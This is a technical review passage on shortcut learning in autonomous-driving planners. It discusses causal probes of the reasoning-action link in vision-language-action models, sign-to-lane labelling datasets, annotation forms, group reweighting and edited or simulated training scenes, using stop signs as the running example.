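Retraining a model without one of its inputs is expensive, and an outsider usually can't do it. Song and colleagues therefore devised the *Causal Probe*, a test for models that are already trained. It makes a small false change to the textual priors and leaves the images unchanged. They argue that if a planner relies on the scene and its own reasoning, its plan should hardly change.

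The first version adds a sideways component to the car's stated velocity, equal to a fraction δ of its speed. The researchers measure how far the end of the plan moves and divide by how far the false velocity would carry the car:

relative intervention degree = distance between the two endpoints / (δ × speed × planning time)

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a δ of 0.1 adds 1 metre per second sideways, or 3 metres over a three-second plan. A ratio of 0 means the plan did not change, and a ratio of 1 means its endpoint moved the full 3 metres.

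They applied this to the model with written reasons after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate plans and a properly structured answer.

| δ | Average movement of the endpoint | Relative intervention degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.08 | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At the smallest change, the plan moved as far as the false velocity implied, and at larger changes it moved about twice as far. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model with no special training for this task, had a ratio of 1.35 at a δ of 0.10.

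Some reaction is reasonable, because even a good planner needs the car's speed. But cars rarely slide sideways, and a ratio above 1 means the planner amplified the false information, so this reaction is hard to defend as proper use of speed.

The second version mirrors the car's past path from left to right and leaves its current state unchanged. This reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. In every case that the researchers inspected by hand, the written reasons still matched the images, so the model would give correct reasons for a left turn and then plan a right turn. In another example, a car was waiting at a red light while people crossed. When the researchers gave the model a false sideways velocity, it still listed the light and the pedestrians as reasons to remain stopped, but its planned path swerved sideways.

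Better descriptions did not fix this. Song and colleagues added a reward for mentioning the lights, signs and road users that mattered in each scene. The models learned to mention over 70 per cent of them, but the two versions' plans still moved by 5.77 and 4.42 metres at a δ of 0.10. A model could therefore correctly write that a stop sign governs its lane, yet base its braking on its recorded speed.

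The researchers also cite attention weights as evidence that planning bypasses the reasoning, but this evidence is weaker than the results from changing the inputs. In the final layer, 27 per cent of the planned path's attention went to the textual priors, 19 per cent to the written reasons and under 2 per cent to the images. The written reasons' share is still sizeable, and in the earlier layers they received more attention than the priors. Attention weights alone also don't measure how much each input contributes to the plan.

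*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about written reasons with two other models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. The researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had camera images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 and a small one on OpenREAD once the images were removed. Unlike Song and colleagues, the researchers found that the images contributed to the plan.

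### Reasons that change the decision

A written reason can also influence the action without making it more sensitive to the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) studied this with counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. The study used 8,005 dashcam videos of accidents, hazards and ordinary driving. One version of each model learned to describe the video and choose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep" (keep the current speed). The other also wrote a counterfactual question and answer before choosing.

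They tested five models with one to seven billion parameters. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the answer was "stop" | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Correct when the answer was "decelerate" | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Correct when the answer was "keep" | 59.3% | 45.1% |
| Chose "stop" or "decelerate" in normal driving | 25.0% | 69.0% |

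The training mostly made the model more inclined to slow down, whether or not there was a reason to, so the first row alone is not evidence that the reasoning helped it recognise danger. Half of the test videos called for "keep" and a quarter for each of the other actions, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from about 45 to 43 per cent. Always choosing "keep" would have scored 50 per cent. The tendency to slow down persisted after reinforcement learning, even when Oh and Lee removed a reward that favoured correct stops.

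A heatmap method tested whether counterfactual training had made the model better at using the cause of each accident. It measured how much the image regions that influenced the model's words overlapped with the object that caused the accident. For the decision, the overlap was 17.4 per cent without counterfactual training and 17.5 per cent with it.

They also masked different parts of the video and counted how often the decision changed.

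| Part masked | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Random background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mainly when the mask covered the cause. The model changed about half of its decisions whatever the mask covered, though some of those changes may have been random. After counterfactual training, a smaller model, InternVL2-2B, changed 45.1 per cent of its decisions when the mask covered the cause and 40.4 per cent when it covered irrelevant objects, but the gap was similar without that training.

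Oh and Lee suggest that training rewarded the model for producing the right words without tying them to anything in the picture. They first tested whether words about danger made the model cautious by adding either alarming or neutral text to videos of normal driving. The model with counterfactual training chose to slow down more often after neutral text than after alarming text, so words about danger can't fully explain its caution.

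The training labels have weaknesses too, because another vision-language model wrote them. In a human check of 100 examples, 14 had serious errors or described things that weren't there. Qwen2.5-VL-3B shifted in the same direction on the 86 usable examples.

At a stop sign, such training might raise the number of correct stops and the number of needless ones together.

### Better driving and evidence that reasons matter

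Other researchers report that reasoning improves driving. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two such systems, Drive-R1 (2025) and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (first released in 2025 and revised in 2026), achieved smaller path errors or fewer collisions. These gains may well be real and are a good reason to keep working on written reasoning, but they don't show how the reasoning helps. Learning to describe a scene can improve the features that a network uses for both description and planning, even if the plan doesn't depend on the written description. The reason tags in BDD-OIA may have helped Xu and colleagues' network in a similar way.

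A reported gain in planning may sometimes come from the test. Earlier researchers had reported better planning using OmniDrive, a dataset with counterfactual reasoning. When Oh and Lee examined it, the model trained with counterfactuals moved at least half a metre sideways in 1.9 per cent of its plans, compared with 6.6 per cent for the model trained without them. Even where the human driver had moved that far sideways, the figures were only 5.6 and 18.9 per cent. Most recorded paths are straight, so a planner that rarely turns can have a low average error.

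More direct evidence would come from changing the reasons and observing the plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* proposes two tests: editing the written text without changing the scene, and removing the object the text cites from the scene, then letting the model write new reasons and a new plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* adds that changing an irrelevant part of the text should not change the action.

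For the main road with a side road's stop sign in view, the first test could look like this:

| Change to the written reason | Plan depends on the reason | Plan does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword "the sign faces the side road" | Carry on | Carry on |
| Change a remark about the weather from "sunny" to "bright" | Carry on | Carry on |
| Replace the reason with "the sign governs this lane" | Brake | Carry on |

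The third row separates the two kinds of policy, but the inserted reason is false, and a careful planner might reject it because the images show otherwise. This could partly explain the unchanged paths in *CausalDriveBench*. However, the effect was small after *CausalDriveBench* removed the images, which suggests that the text had little influence to begin with.

A fairer test would use a fact that the images don't show. Suppose a car is at its stop line with the way clear, and the model receives one frame and no record of past motion. The right action depends on whether the car has just stopped for the sign or is still rolling the last few centimetres to the line. If the tester changes only that statement in the written reason, a policy that uses its reasons should set off in the first case and finish stopping in the second.

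Passing this test would show that the reason affects the action, but the reason could still be wrong. If a model outputs "there is a stop sign, so the car must stop" and then brakes at the slanting junction, the sentence accurately describes the model's decision rule, but that rule is still the shortcut.

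## Collecting and labelling data to weaken the cue

In the invented set of 10,000 junction scenes, a policy that stops for every visible sign is wrong in only 100. A policy can learn the rest of the rule only from those 100 scenes. A developer can collect more such scenes, label them in more detail, weight them more heavily in training, or create new ones by editing and simulation.

### Searching for scenes where the cue fails

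Ordinary driving logs already contain many conflict cases of one kind, because every lawful stop at a stop sign ends with the car setting off, often while the sign is still in view. The developer only has to keep those frames and record that the car has already stopped. Signs for other roads, signs hidden behind parked lorries, and pictures of stop signs on clothing or vehicles are much rarer, and someone has to look for them.

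Developers can search the recordings of whole fleets. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists instrumented test cars, crowdsourced vehicles and roadside sensors among the sources of real scenes. It also lists shadow mode, in which the driving software makes plans in the background while a person drives.

Labelling everything would cost too much, so the developer needs a way to choose. Xu, Cui and colleagues sum up recent selection methods in a score:

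value of a scene = *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × uncertainty + *w*₃ × novelty

Risk measures how dangerous the scene is, uncertainty measures how uncertain the current model's output is for that scene, and novelty measures how far the scene is from the existing training data. The weights *w* set the importance of each.

The slanting junction could easily score low on all three. Nothing dangerous happens when a human driver passes it. A policy that brakes for every visible sign has low uncertainty there, and the scene looks much like other junctions in the training data.

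In shadow mode, the developer can look for moments when the software plans to brake and the driver doesn't. But the driver controls the car's speed. If the software relies on speed as a cue, it may not plan to brake for the side road's sign, and the search would then miss the scene.

A search aimed at stop signs can combine a sign detector with the driver's behaviour instead.

| Conflict case | What the program searches for |
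|---|---|
| Sign for another road | The detector reports a stop sign, but the driver does not slow down |
| Picture of a sign on clothing or a lorry | The detector reports a stop sign that moves along the street or is missing from the map |
| Hidden governing sign | The driver stops with nothing ahead and no sign detected, or the map contains a sign that the detector missed |
| Car that has already stopped | The car sets off from a standstill at a known sign |

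Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers in the invented dataset roll through governing signs fast enough to meet the condition in the first row. The search then returns these 95 violations and the 40 signs for other roads, so annotators have to inspect 135 scenes rather than all 1,940 with a visible sign. They still have to inspect those scenes, because automatically using the driver's action as the label would mislabel 95 of the 135 and train the policy to run stop signs.

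Xu and colleagues likewise recommend manual labels for rare or safety-critical scenes and cheaper automatic labels for common ones. They also recommend recording which scenes went into each version of a model, so that engineers can trace an improvement or a new fault to particular data.

A large collection may still come from very few places. A fleet that passes one slanting junction every day could record it 4,000 times, and a network could learn to rely on the junction's hedge instead of the direction of its sign. If most of the recordings come from one city, features of that city start to predict "go". Steinmann and colleagues call such a correlation "sampling-induced". Recording signs that do apply to the car on the same streets would weaken the correlation.

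### Linking signs to lanes

Collecting more scenes helps little if the labels don't record which road a sign controls. *OpenLane-V2* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset that records this relation for traffic lights and some signs. The dataset covers 2,000 short scenes from seven American cities and Singapore, taken from the existing datasets Argoverse 2 and nuScenes.

Annotators drew a box around each traffic light, road marking or sign in the front camera image. Existing maps supplied the centreline of each lane near the car as a directed path in three dimensions. The annotators then linked each light or sign to the lanes it controls. This produced a table of zeros and ones for each frame, with a row for every lane and a column for every light or sign.

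The dataset contains 1.9 million links, but most of them join one lane to the next. It has about 258,000 boxes for lights, markings and signs, each of which controls 0.52 to 0.91 lanes on average, depending on the part of the dataset. That gives roughly 130,000 to 235,000 links between these items and the lanes they control.

The averages of 0.71 and 0.54 in the two training sets also imply that at least 29 and 46 per cent of the lights and signs, respectively, control none of the annotated lanes. Some of these objects may be unreadable or control lanes beyond the annotated area, which extends 50 metres ahead. Even so, a light or sign in view often seems to have no bearing on the lanes nearby.

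Stop signs are missing from the dataset. Its 13 categories cover the colours of traffic lights, signs and markings about direction (such as "no left turn"), and objects whose meaning the annotators could not make out. Adding stop signs would also require changing the linking rules. Wang and colleagues link an object that carries no information about direction only to lanes where cars must go straight. A stop sign carries no such information, but it normally applies to every lane of its approach, including turning lanes.

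Predicting the links was hard for the networks of the time. The best of the four that Wang and colleagues tested scored 19.3 out of 100 on one half of the dataset and 14.2 on the other. The score also drops when a network misses the lane or the sign, so it understates how well the network linked those it found.

The dataset is still in use. *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026) describes relabelling one half with lane boundaries as well as connections, and *TopoCurve* (2026) used both halves as a benchmark in October 2026. However, *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025) warns that training and validation locations overlap substantially in datasets of this type, so higher scores may partly reflect memorised streets.

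### Whether the links improve driving

Wang and colleagues did not test planning, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with six planners in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained each planner to locate and classify lights and signs as an additional task. Where links to lanes were available, a program also found the car's own lane, selected the lights and signs that control it, and wrote a sentence listing them by type, for example a green light and a no-right-turn sign. A language network then converted the sentence into numbers for the planner.

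At the slanting junction, a correct sentence of this kind would leave out the side road's stop sign. The planner would no longer have to learn from 40 scenes which signs to ignore, because a separate network trained on many more examples would already have selected the relevant ones.

On the nuScenes dataset, the planner VAD had an average path error of 0.72 metres and a collision rate of 0.22 per cent. Sentences that only linked signs to lanes reduced these to 0.62 metres and 0.18 per cent. But sentences that described how the lanes connect, without mentioning signs, did about as well, with 0.63 metres and 0.16 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from a better description of the road.

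Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison that is more relevant to the difference between visible and governing signs. They gave VAD the links as a graph instead of a sentence, with one version covering the car's own lane and another covering the whole scene.

| Links given to VAD | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| Own lane only | 0.62 m | 0.23% |
| All lanes | 0.64 m | 0.50% |

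With links for the whole scene, the planner had more than twice as many collisions as without any links. Zhang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant lanes and signs distracted it. The links for other lanes were correct, so correct labels about signs can make driving worse if the planner can't identify which ones apply to it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the table does not include variation between training runs and open-loop tests on nuScenes have the weaknesses described earlier.

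In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, adding both the additional task and the links raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 56.4 and that of a newer planner, DriveTransformer, from 63.5 to 68.3. Both planners also became less efficient, with VAD's efficiency score falling from 157.9 to 125.6. Zhang and colleagues interpret this drop as a correction of over-aggressive driving. This is plausible because the planners completed more routes successfully, but unnecessary braking would also lower efficiency. Counting how often the planners stop at signs that govern other roads would distinguish between the two explanations.

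Labelling both the type and position of signs helped more than labelling position alone. On NAVSIMv2, a planner called LTF scored 25.1 originally and 28.9 with the additional task. It scored 26.2 when the labels gave only positions, and 26.7 when they covered only traffic lights. This suggests that labelling signs helps planning in general, but the labels came from a detector trained on OpenLane-V2, so they did not include stop signs.

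### Recording why the car acted

Labels that link signs to lanes describe the road, but they don't record whether the car has already stopped or whether something other than the sign made it stop. NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), records the driving decision and its causes. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier written explanations for vague descriptions of the action, irrelevant remarks, and causes that appear only later in the video.

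To prevent these faults, annotators work from a fixed list of driving decisions and an open list of causes. They label slowing to and holding at a stop line, red light or similar control point as "stop for static constraints", separately from yielding to other road users. They can also record whether there is a stop or yield sign, whether the junction is an all-way stop, and where the stop line is, whereas BDD-OIA has a single "traffic sign" box for all of this.

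The timing of the label also differs from that in BDD-OIA. For a stop at a sign, the annotator marks a keyframe half a second before the car starts to slow down. The labelling tool then separates the two seconds before the keyframe from the six seconds after it.

1. From the first two seconds only, the annotator records the things that could influence the next decision.
2. The annotator watches the rest, discards clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and selects the first decision after the keyframe.
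3. The annotator writes an explanation that uses only causes recorded in the first step, with route or legal information where it applies.

The keyframe comes before the braking, so the car's speed does not yet reflect the decision to brake. This removes one motion cue from the labelled examples, although the car may already be slowing for another reason.

A second annotator checks each example, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 per cent of them again. They look for missing causes, circular reasoning and causes that don't explain the decision. People label only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a program finds keyframes from changes in the car's motion, and a large model such as GPT-5 writes the labels, again with instructions to take causes from the first two seconds.

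To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them in 2,000 examples. Its answers agreed with human evaluation 92 per cent of the time. Structured explanations scored 132.8 per cent higher than free-form ones on causal relationships, or about 2.3 times as high. If the scale ends at 100, the free-form explanations scored at most 43. GPT-5 was also among the models that wrote the labels, so a comparison by human evaluators on the same examples would be stronger evidence.

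The score measures the explanations rather than the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports significant improvements over models trained without reasoning. However, *CausalDriveBench* found that inserting false reasons hardly changed the paths planned by a later model in the same family. Good cause labels may improve what the network learns to recognise without making its plan depend on the stated cause.

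Two of the labelling rules could also hide conflict cases. Annotators record only causes that directly influence the decision, so they leave out a side road's sign that the driver rightly ignored. The scheme has a scenario for pedestrians who are waiting to cross when the car need not yield, but no equivalent for signs. Under the second rule, annotators favour the most immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than a red light further on. A car second in line at a stop sign would therefore be labelled "stopped vehicle", even though it must stop again at the line once the vehicle ahead has gone.

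### A sample annotation form

A form based on the intended rule would ask about each stop sign, including those that don't apply. Annotators would fill it in from a short clip and a map of the junction.

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What the object is | Roadside sign; sign held by a person or mounted on a school bus; picture on clothing, a lorry or a poster |
| Approach it controls | The car's own; another; none; cannot tell |
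| Whether it applies to the planned movement | Yes; no, because of a plaque; cannot tell |
| Legal stopping point | Limit line, crosswalk or edge of the crossing road, marked on the image |
| Whether the car has already stopped for it | No; yes, with the time; cannot tell |
| Traffic that has priority | Each road user marked; none; cannot tell |
| Other reasons to stop | All that apply; none |
| Evidence in the model's input | Sign visible; line or marking only; earlier frames only; none |

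A program can then work out the action label. For an ordinary roadside sign:

governs = the sign controls the car's approach and applies to its planned movement

must stop = governs, and the car has not yet stopped for the sign

must wait = governs, the car has stopped, and other traffic has priority

The label is "stop" if the car must stop or wait, or if there is another reason to stop, and "go" otherwise. If an answer the program needs is "cannot tell", the scene goes to a second annotator instead of receiving a guessed label. Signs held by people, signs on school buses and all-way stops need their own versions of the last few steps because different rules apply to them.

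| | Side road's sign at the slanting junction | Car waiting at its line | Governing sign behind a lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Another | The car's own | The car's own |
| Already stopped | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Traffic with priority | Not applicable | None | Not needed yet |
| Other reasons to stop | None | None | None |
| Evidence in the input | Sign visible | Earlier frames only | Line only |
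| Action label | Go | Go | Stop |

A developer could find every conflict case in such a dataset with a simple search, such as one for visible signs that control another approach. The form also records every reason to stop, so an annotator doesn't have to choose between a red light and people on the crossing.

Annotators should decide which approach a sign controls before they see what the driver did. Otherwise they may infer the answer from the braking, as the BDD-X workers could. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a similar separation for 150 examples from the model Alpamayo 1.5. Its annotators don't use the planned path when they judge whether the stated reasons are reliable, so that a plausible path can't make a poor reason look better.

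In the invented dataset, 2,000 scenes contain a stop sign, visible or hidden. Labelling eight fields per scene requires 16,000 answers, far fewer than the 338,000 decisions needed to label every concept in the BDD-OIA training images. But each answer takes longer, and annotators can identify the 60 hidden signs only from a map or earlier frames.

### Giving rare scenes more weight

Once the groups are known, a developer can change their influence without collecting more data. The simplest way is to give each group the same total weight. With 10,000 scenes in four groups, each group gets a total weight of 2,500.

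| Scene | Number | Weight of each scene | "Sign visible, so stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sign that governs the car | 1,900 | 1.32 | Right |
| Visible sign that does not govern the car | 40 | 62.5 | Wrong |
| Governing sign hidden from the camera | 60 | 41.7 | Wrong |
| Neither | 8,000 | 0.31 | Right |

The cue is now right for half of the total weight, so its accuracy drops from 99 to 50 per cent. It also no longer helps to reduce the loss. "Stop" and "go" have equal weight whether or not a sign is visible, so a model that uses only the cue can do no better than give each a probability of one half. Its loss is then 0.693 nats, the same as for a model that ignores the image. In the original dataset, the cue achieved 89 per cent of the possible reduction in loss.

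However, a few scenes now influence training far more than the others. Each of the 40 scenes with a sign for another road has a weight of 62.5, which is 200 times the weight of a scene without a sign. If an annotator tags one governing sign "go" by mistake, its scene joins this group and gets a weight of 61, equal to the combined weight of 46 correctly tagged scenes with governing signs.

If annotators get 1 per cent of all tags wrong at random, they will tag about 19 governing signs as signs for other roads, alongside the 40 real ones, and about 80 empty junctions as hidden signs, alongside the 60 real ones. The 100 or so wrong tags then carry about 22 per cent of the total weight instead of 1 per cent. A developer should have several people check the rare scenes before using such weights.

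Even with perfect tags, the weighted average is much noisier. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision is

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here it is 10,000² / 264,000, or about 380. Milder weights are a compromise. For example, counting each of the 100 conflict cases ten times lowers the cue's accuracy only to 91 per cent but gives a single wrong tag much less influence.

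Weights also lose their effect if a large network memorises the rare scenes, because its loss on them is then close to zero and remains so when multiplied by 62.5. Adding more junctions would help in this case, but raising the weights on the same 40 would not.

### Training on the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, worst-group training adjusts them as the model learns. It looks for the model that minimises

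the largest average loss in any group

The program measures the loss in each group, gives more weight to groups with high loss, and updates the model with the new weights. Once the model handles scenes with signs for other roads well, the weight of those scenes falls again. Researchers call this method group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

The method works badly if one group is impossible to get right. In the invented example, a policy that follows the cue has its highest loss, 4.90 nats, on the 60 hidden signs, so the method focuses on them. If the images contain no trace of the signs, the model can't distinguish these scenes from the 8,000 empty junctions and must give all of them the same probability *p* of "stop". Its loss is −ln *p* on the hidden signs and −ln(1 − *p*) on the empty junctions. The larger of these two losses is smallest when *p* is one half.

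The policy would then give stopping and going equal probability at every junction without a visible sign. Training would also not push the loss on signs for other roads below 0.69 nats, because that group would no longer be the worst. Weighting the groups equally produces the same even split at junctions without a visible sign, but it still rewards improvement on the other groups. The evidence field in the sample form lets a developer find these scenes and either remove them or add earlier frames or a map to supply the missing information.

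Both methods need a label for the cue as well as for the action, and BDD-OIA has none for visible signs.

### Whac-a-mole with two cues

Labelling only one cue can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs. The task was to classify a car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. Each car appeared against an urban or country background, next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or a country one, such as a cow or horse.

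In 95 per cent of training images, the background matched the type of car, and the object matched it equally often. Both matched in 90.25 per cent of images, and neither in 0.25 per cent. A model trained in the ordinary way was 97.6 per cent accurate on this mix but only 28.4 per cent accurate when both cues were misleading, which is worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues then trained networks with labels for the background, the object or both. They compared group DRO with a method that discards images until all groups are the same size. The drops in the table are in percentage points, measured from each network's accuracy on the usual mix. A plus sign means accuracy rose.

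| Training method | Cues labelled | Usual mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Discarding images | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
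| Discarding images | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | +2.5 | 62.4 |
| Discarding images | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

When group DRO used only the background labels, the drop in accuracy from a misleading object more than doubled. The drop from a misleading background also more than doubled when group DRO used only the object labels. This is probably because balancing the backgrounds removes one easy way to lower the loss but leaves the other, since the object still matches the car in 95 per cent of images.

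Using labels for both cues solved most of the problem but lowered accuracy on the usual mix of images. Accuracy fell most when the method discarded images to make every group as small as the rarest, which meant removing about 99 per cent of the training set.

Some methods try to avoid the need for cue labels by treating whatever a partly trained network has learned as the shortcut. In UrbanCars, the result depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of images and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. When one such method, JTT, used the network from the first pass, it reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. Using the network from the second pass had the opposite effect.

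Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs in ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, but the evidence there is weaker. For example, training against reliance on texture raised the effect of a watermark on the "carton" class from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point increase is a difference of three images.

The UrbanCars experiment does not involve driving, and its stop sign is an incidental cue to the type of car. But a stopping policy also has several cues, including the painted line and the car's speed. If a developer balances the data so that a visible stop sign no longer predicts the action, but leaves speed unbalanced, the policy may rely more on speed. Measuring the policy's reliance on each cue before and after balancing would show whether this happened.

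### Edited and simulated training scenes

Editing images can break a correlation without a long search for natural exceptions. In UrbanCars, Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. They trained a separate final layer for each kind of edit and another layer to weight their outputs. This reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both, while accuracy on the usual mix remained at 96.7 per cent. The method needs no labels for the cues in individual images, but the developer has to know what to swap. The swaps also closely resemble the test, so an unanticipated cue would be harder to handle.

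Simulated scenes have improved driving scores more generally. Zhang and colleagues trained three planners with and without SimScale, a source of simulated driving data, and tested them on NAVSIMv2.

| Planner | Original | Labels for lights and signs | Simulated scenes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.1 | 28.9 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 29.4 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| DrivoR | 48.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 57.9 |

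The simulated scenes helped more than the labels did, and the two together helped most. The NAVSIMv2 score has a term for traffic lights but none for stop signs, so it can't show whether either change affected the stop-sign shortcut.

The simulated data also made the ride less smooth. In the second stage of the test, LTF's score on one comfort measure fell from 75.9 to 42.9, and DiffusionDrive's from 71.0 to 33.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some simulated situations differ too much from real driving. Adding the labels for lights and signs raised the scores to 55.4 and 56.1, still well below their original values.

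Created scenes can also introduce a new spurious cue. Suppose a developer balances the invented dataset by adding signs for other roads to 1,860 photographs, so that there are 1,900 visible signs of each kind. The image editor leaves a faint blur around every sign it adds. A policy can then learn "stop if a sign is visible, unless it has a blurred edge". This rule is right in 3,760 of the 3,800 scenes with a visible sign, or 98.9 per cent, but wrong in the 40 real scenes with signs for other roads, which the edits were meant to help with.

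The developer can prevent this by using the same editor to add governing signs to a similar number of photographs. The blur then appears with both actions, so it predicts neither. Luo and colleagues similarly generated signs on both roads, but their stop line moved with the sign. A more complete set would include both kinds of junction with and without a stop line.

The test set should consist of unedited real scenes. If the same editor produced the training and test images, a policy that relies on the blur will pass the test.

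### Comparing the measures

The measures differ in what they cost and in how closely the evidence for them resembles the problem with stop signs.

| Measure | Main cost | What the developer must know beforehand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching fleets for conflict cases | Access to a fleet, and human checks of each result | Which cue to search for | Mostly reasoning from how training works; no known test isolates the effect on stop signs |
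| Linking signs to lanes | A lane map and a link for every sign | Which lanes each type of sign controls | Better scores for several planners, from labels without stop signs |
| Labelling causes | Trained annotators and several rounds of checking | Which decisions and causes to record | Better explanations; disputed influence on plans |
| Equal weights or group DRO | Little computing, but a label for every cue in every scene | All the cues that matter | Controlled experiments with composite photographs |
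| Edited and simulated scenes | Realistic rendering and checks for new artefacts | What to vary and what to keep fixed | A direct test with two policies, on seven intersections |

Linking signs to lanes requires the least guesswork about what a policy has learned, because the intended rule determines which facts to record. It also makes some of the other measures easier, because a developer can use the links to find conflict cases by searching the labels, sort scenes into groups for weighting, and check whether an edited sign faces the right road.

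The remaining measures work only against cues that someone has already thought of. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about what they are. For a stop sign, traffic law provides part of that assumption by specifying which facts should decide the action, but it doesn't list the cues a policy might use instead, such as blurred edges, hedges and billboards.
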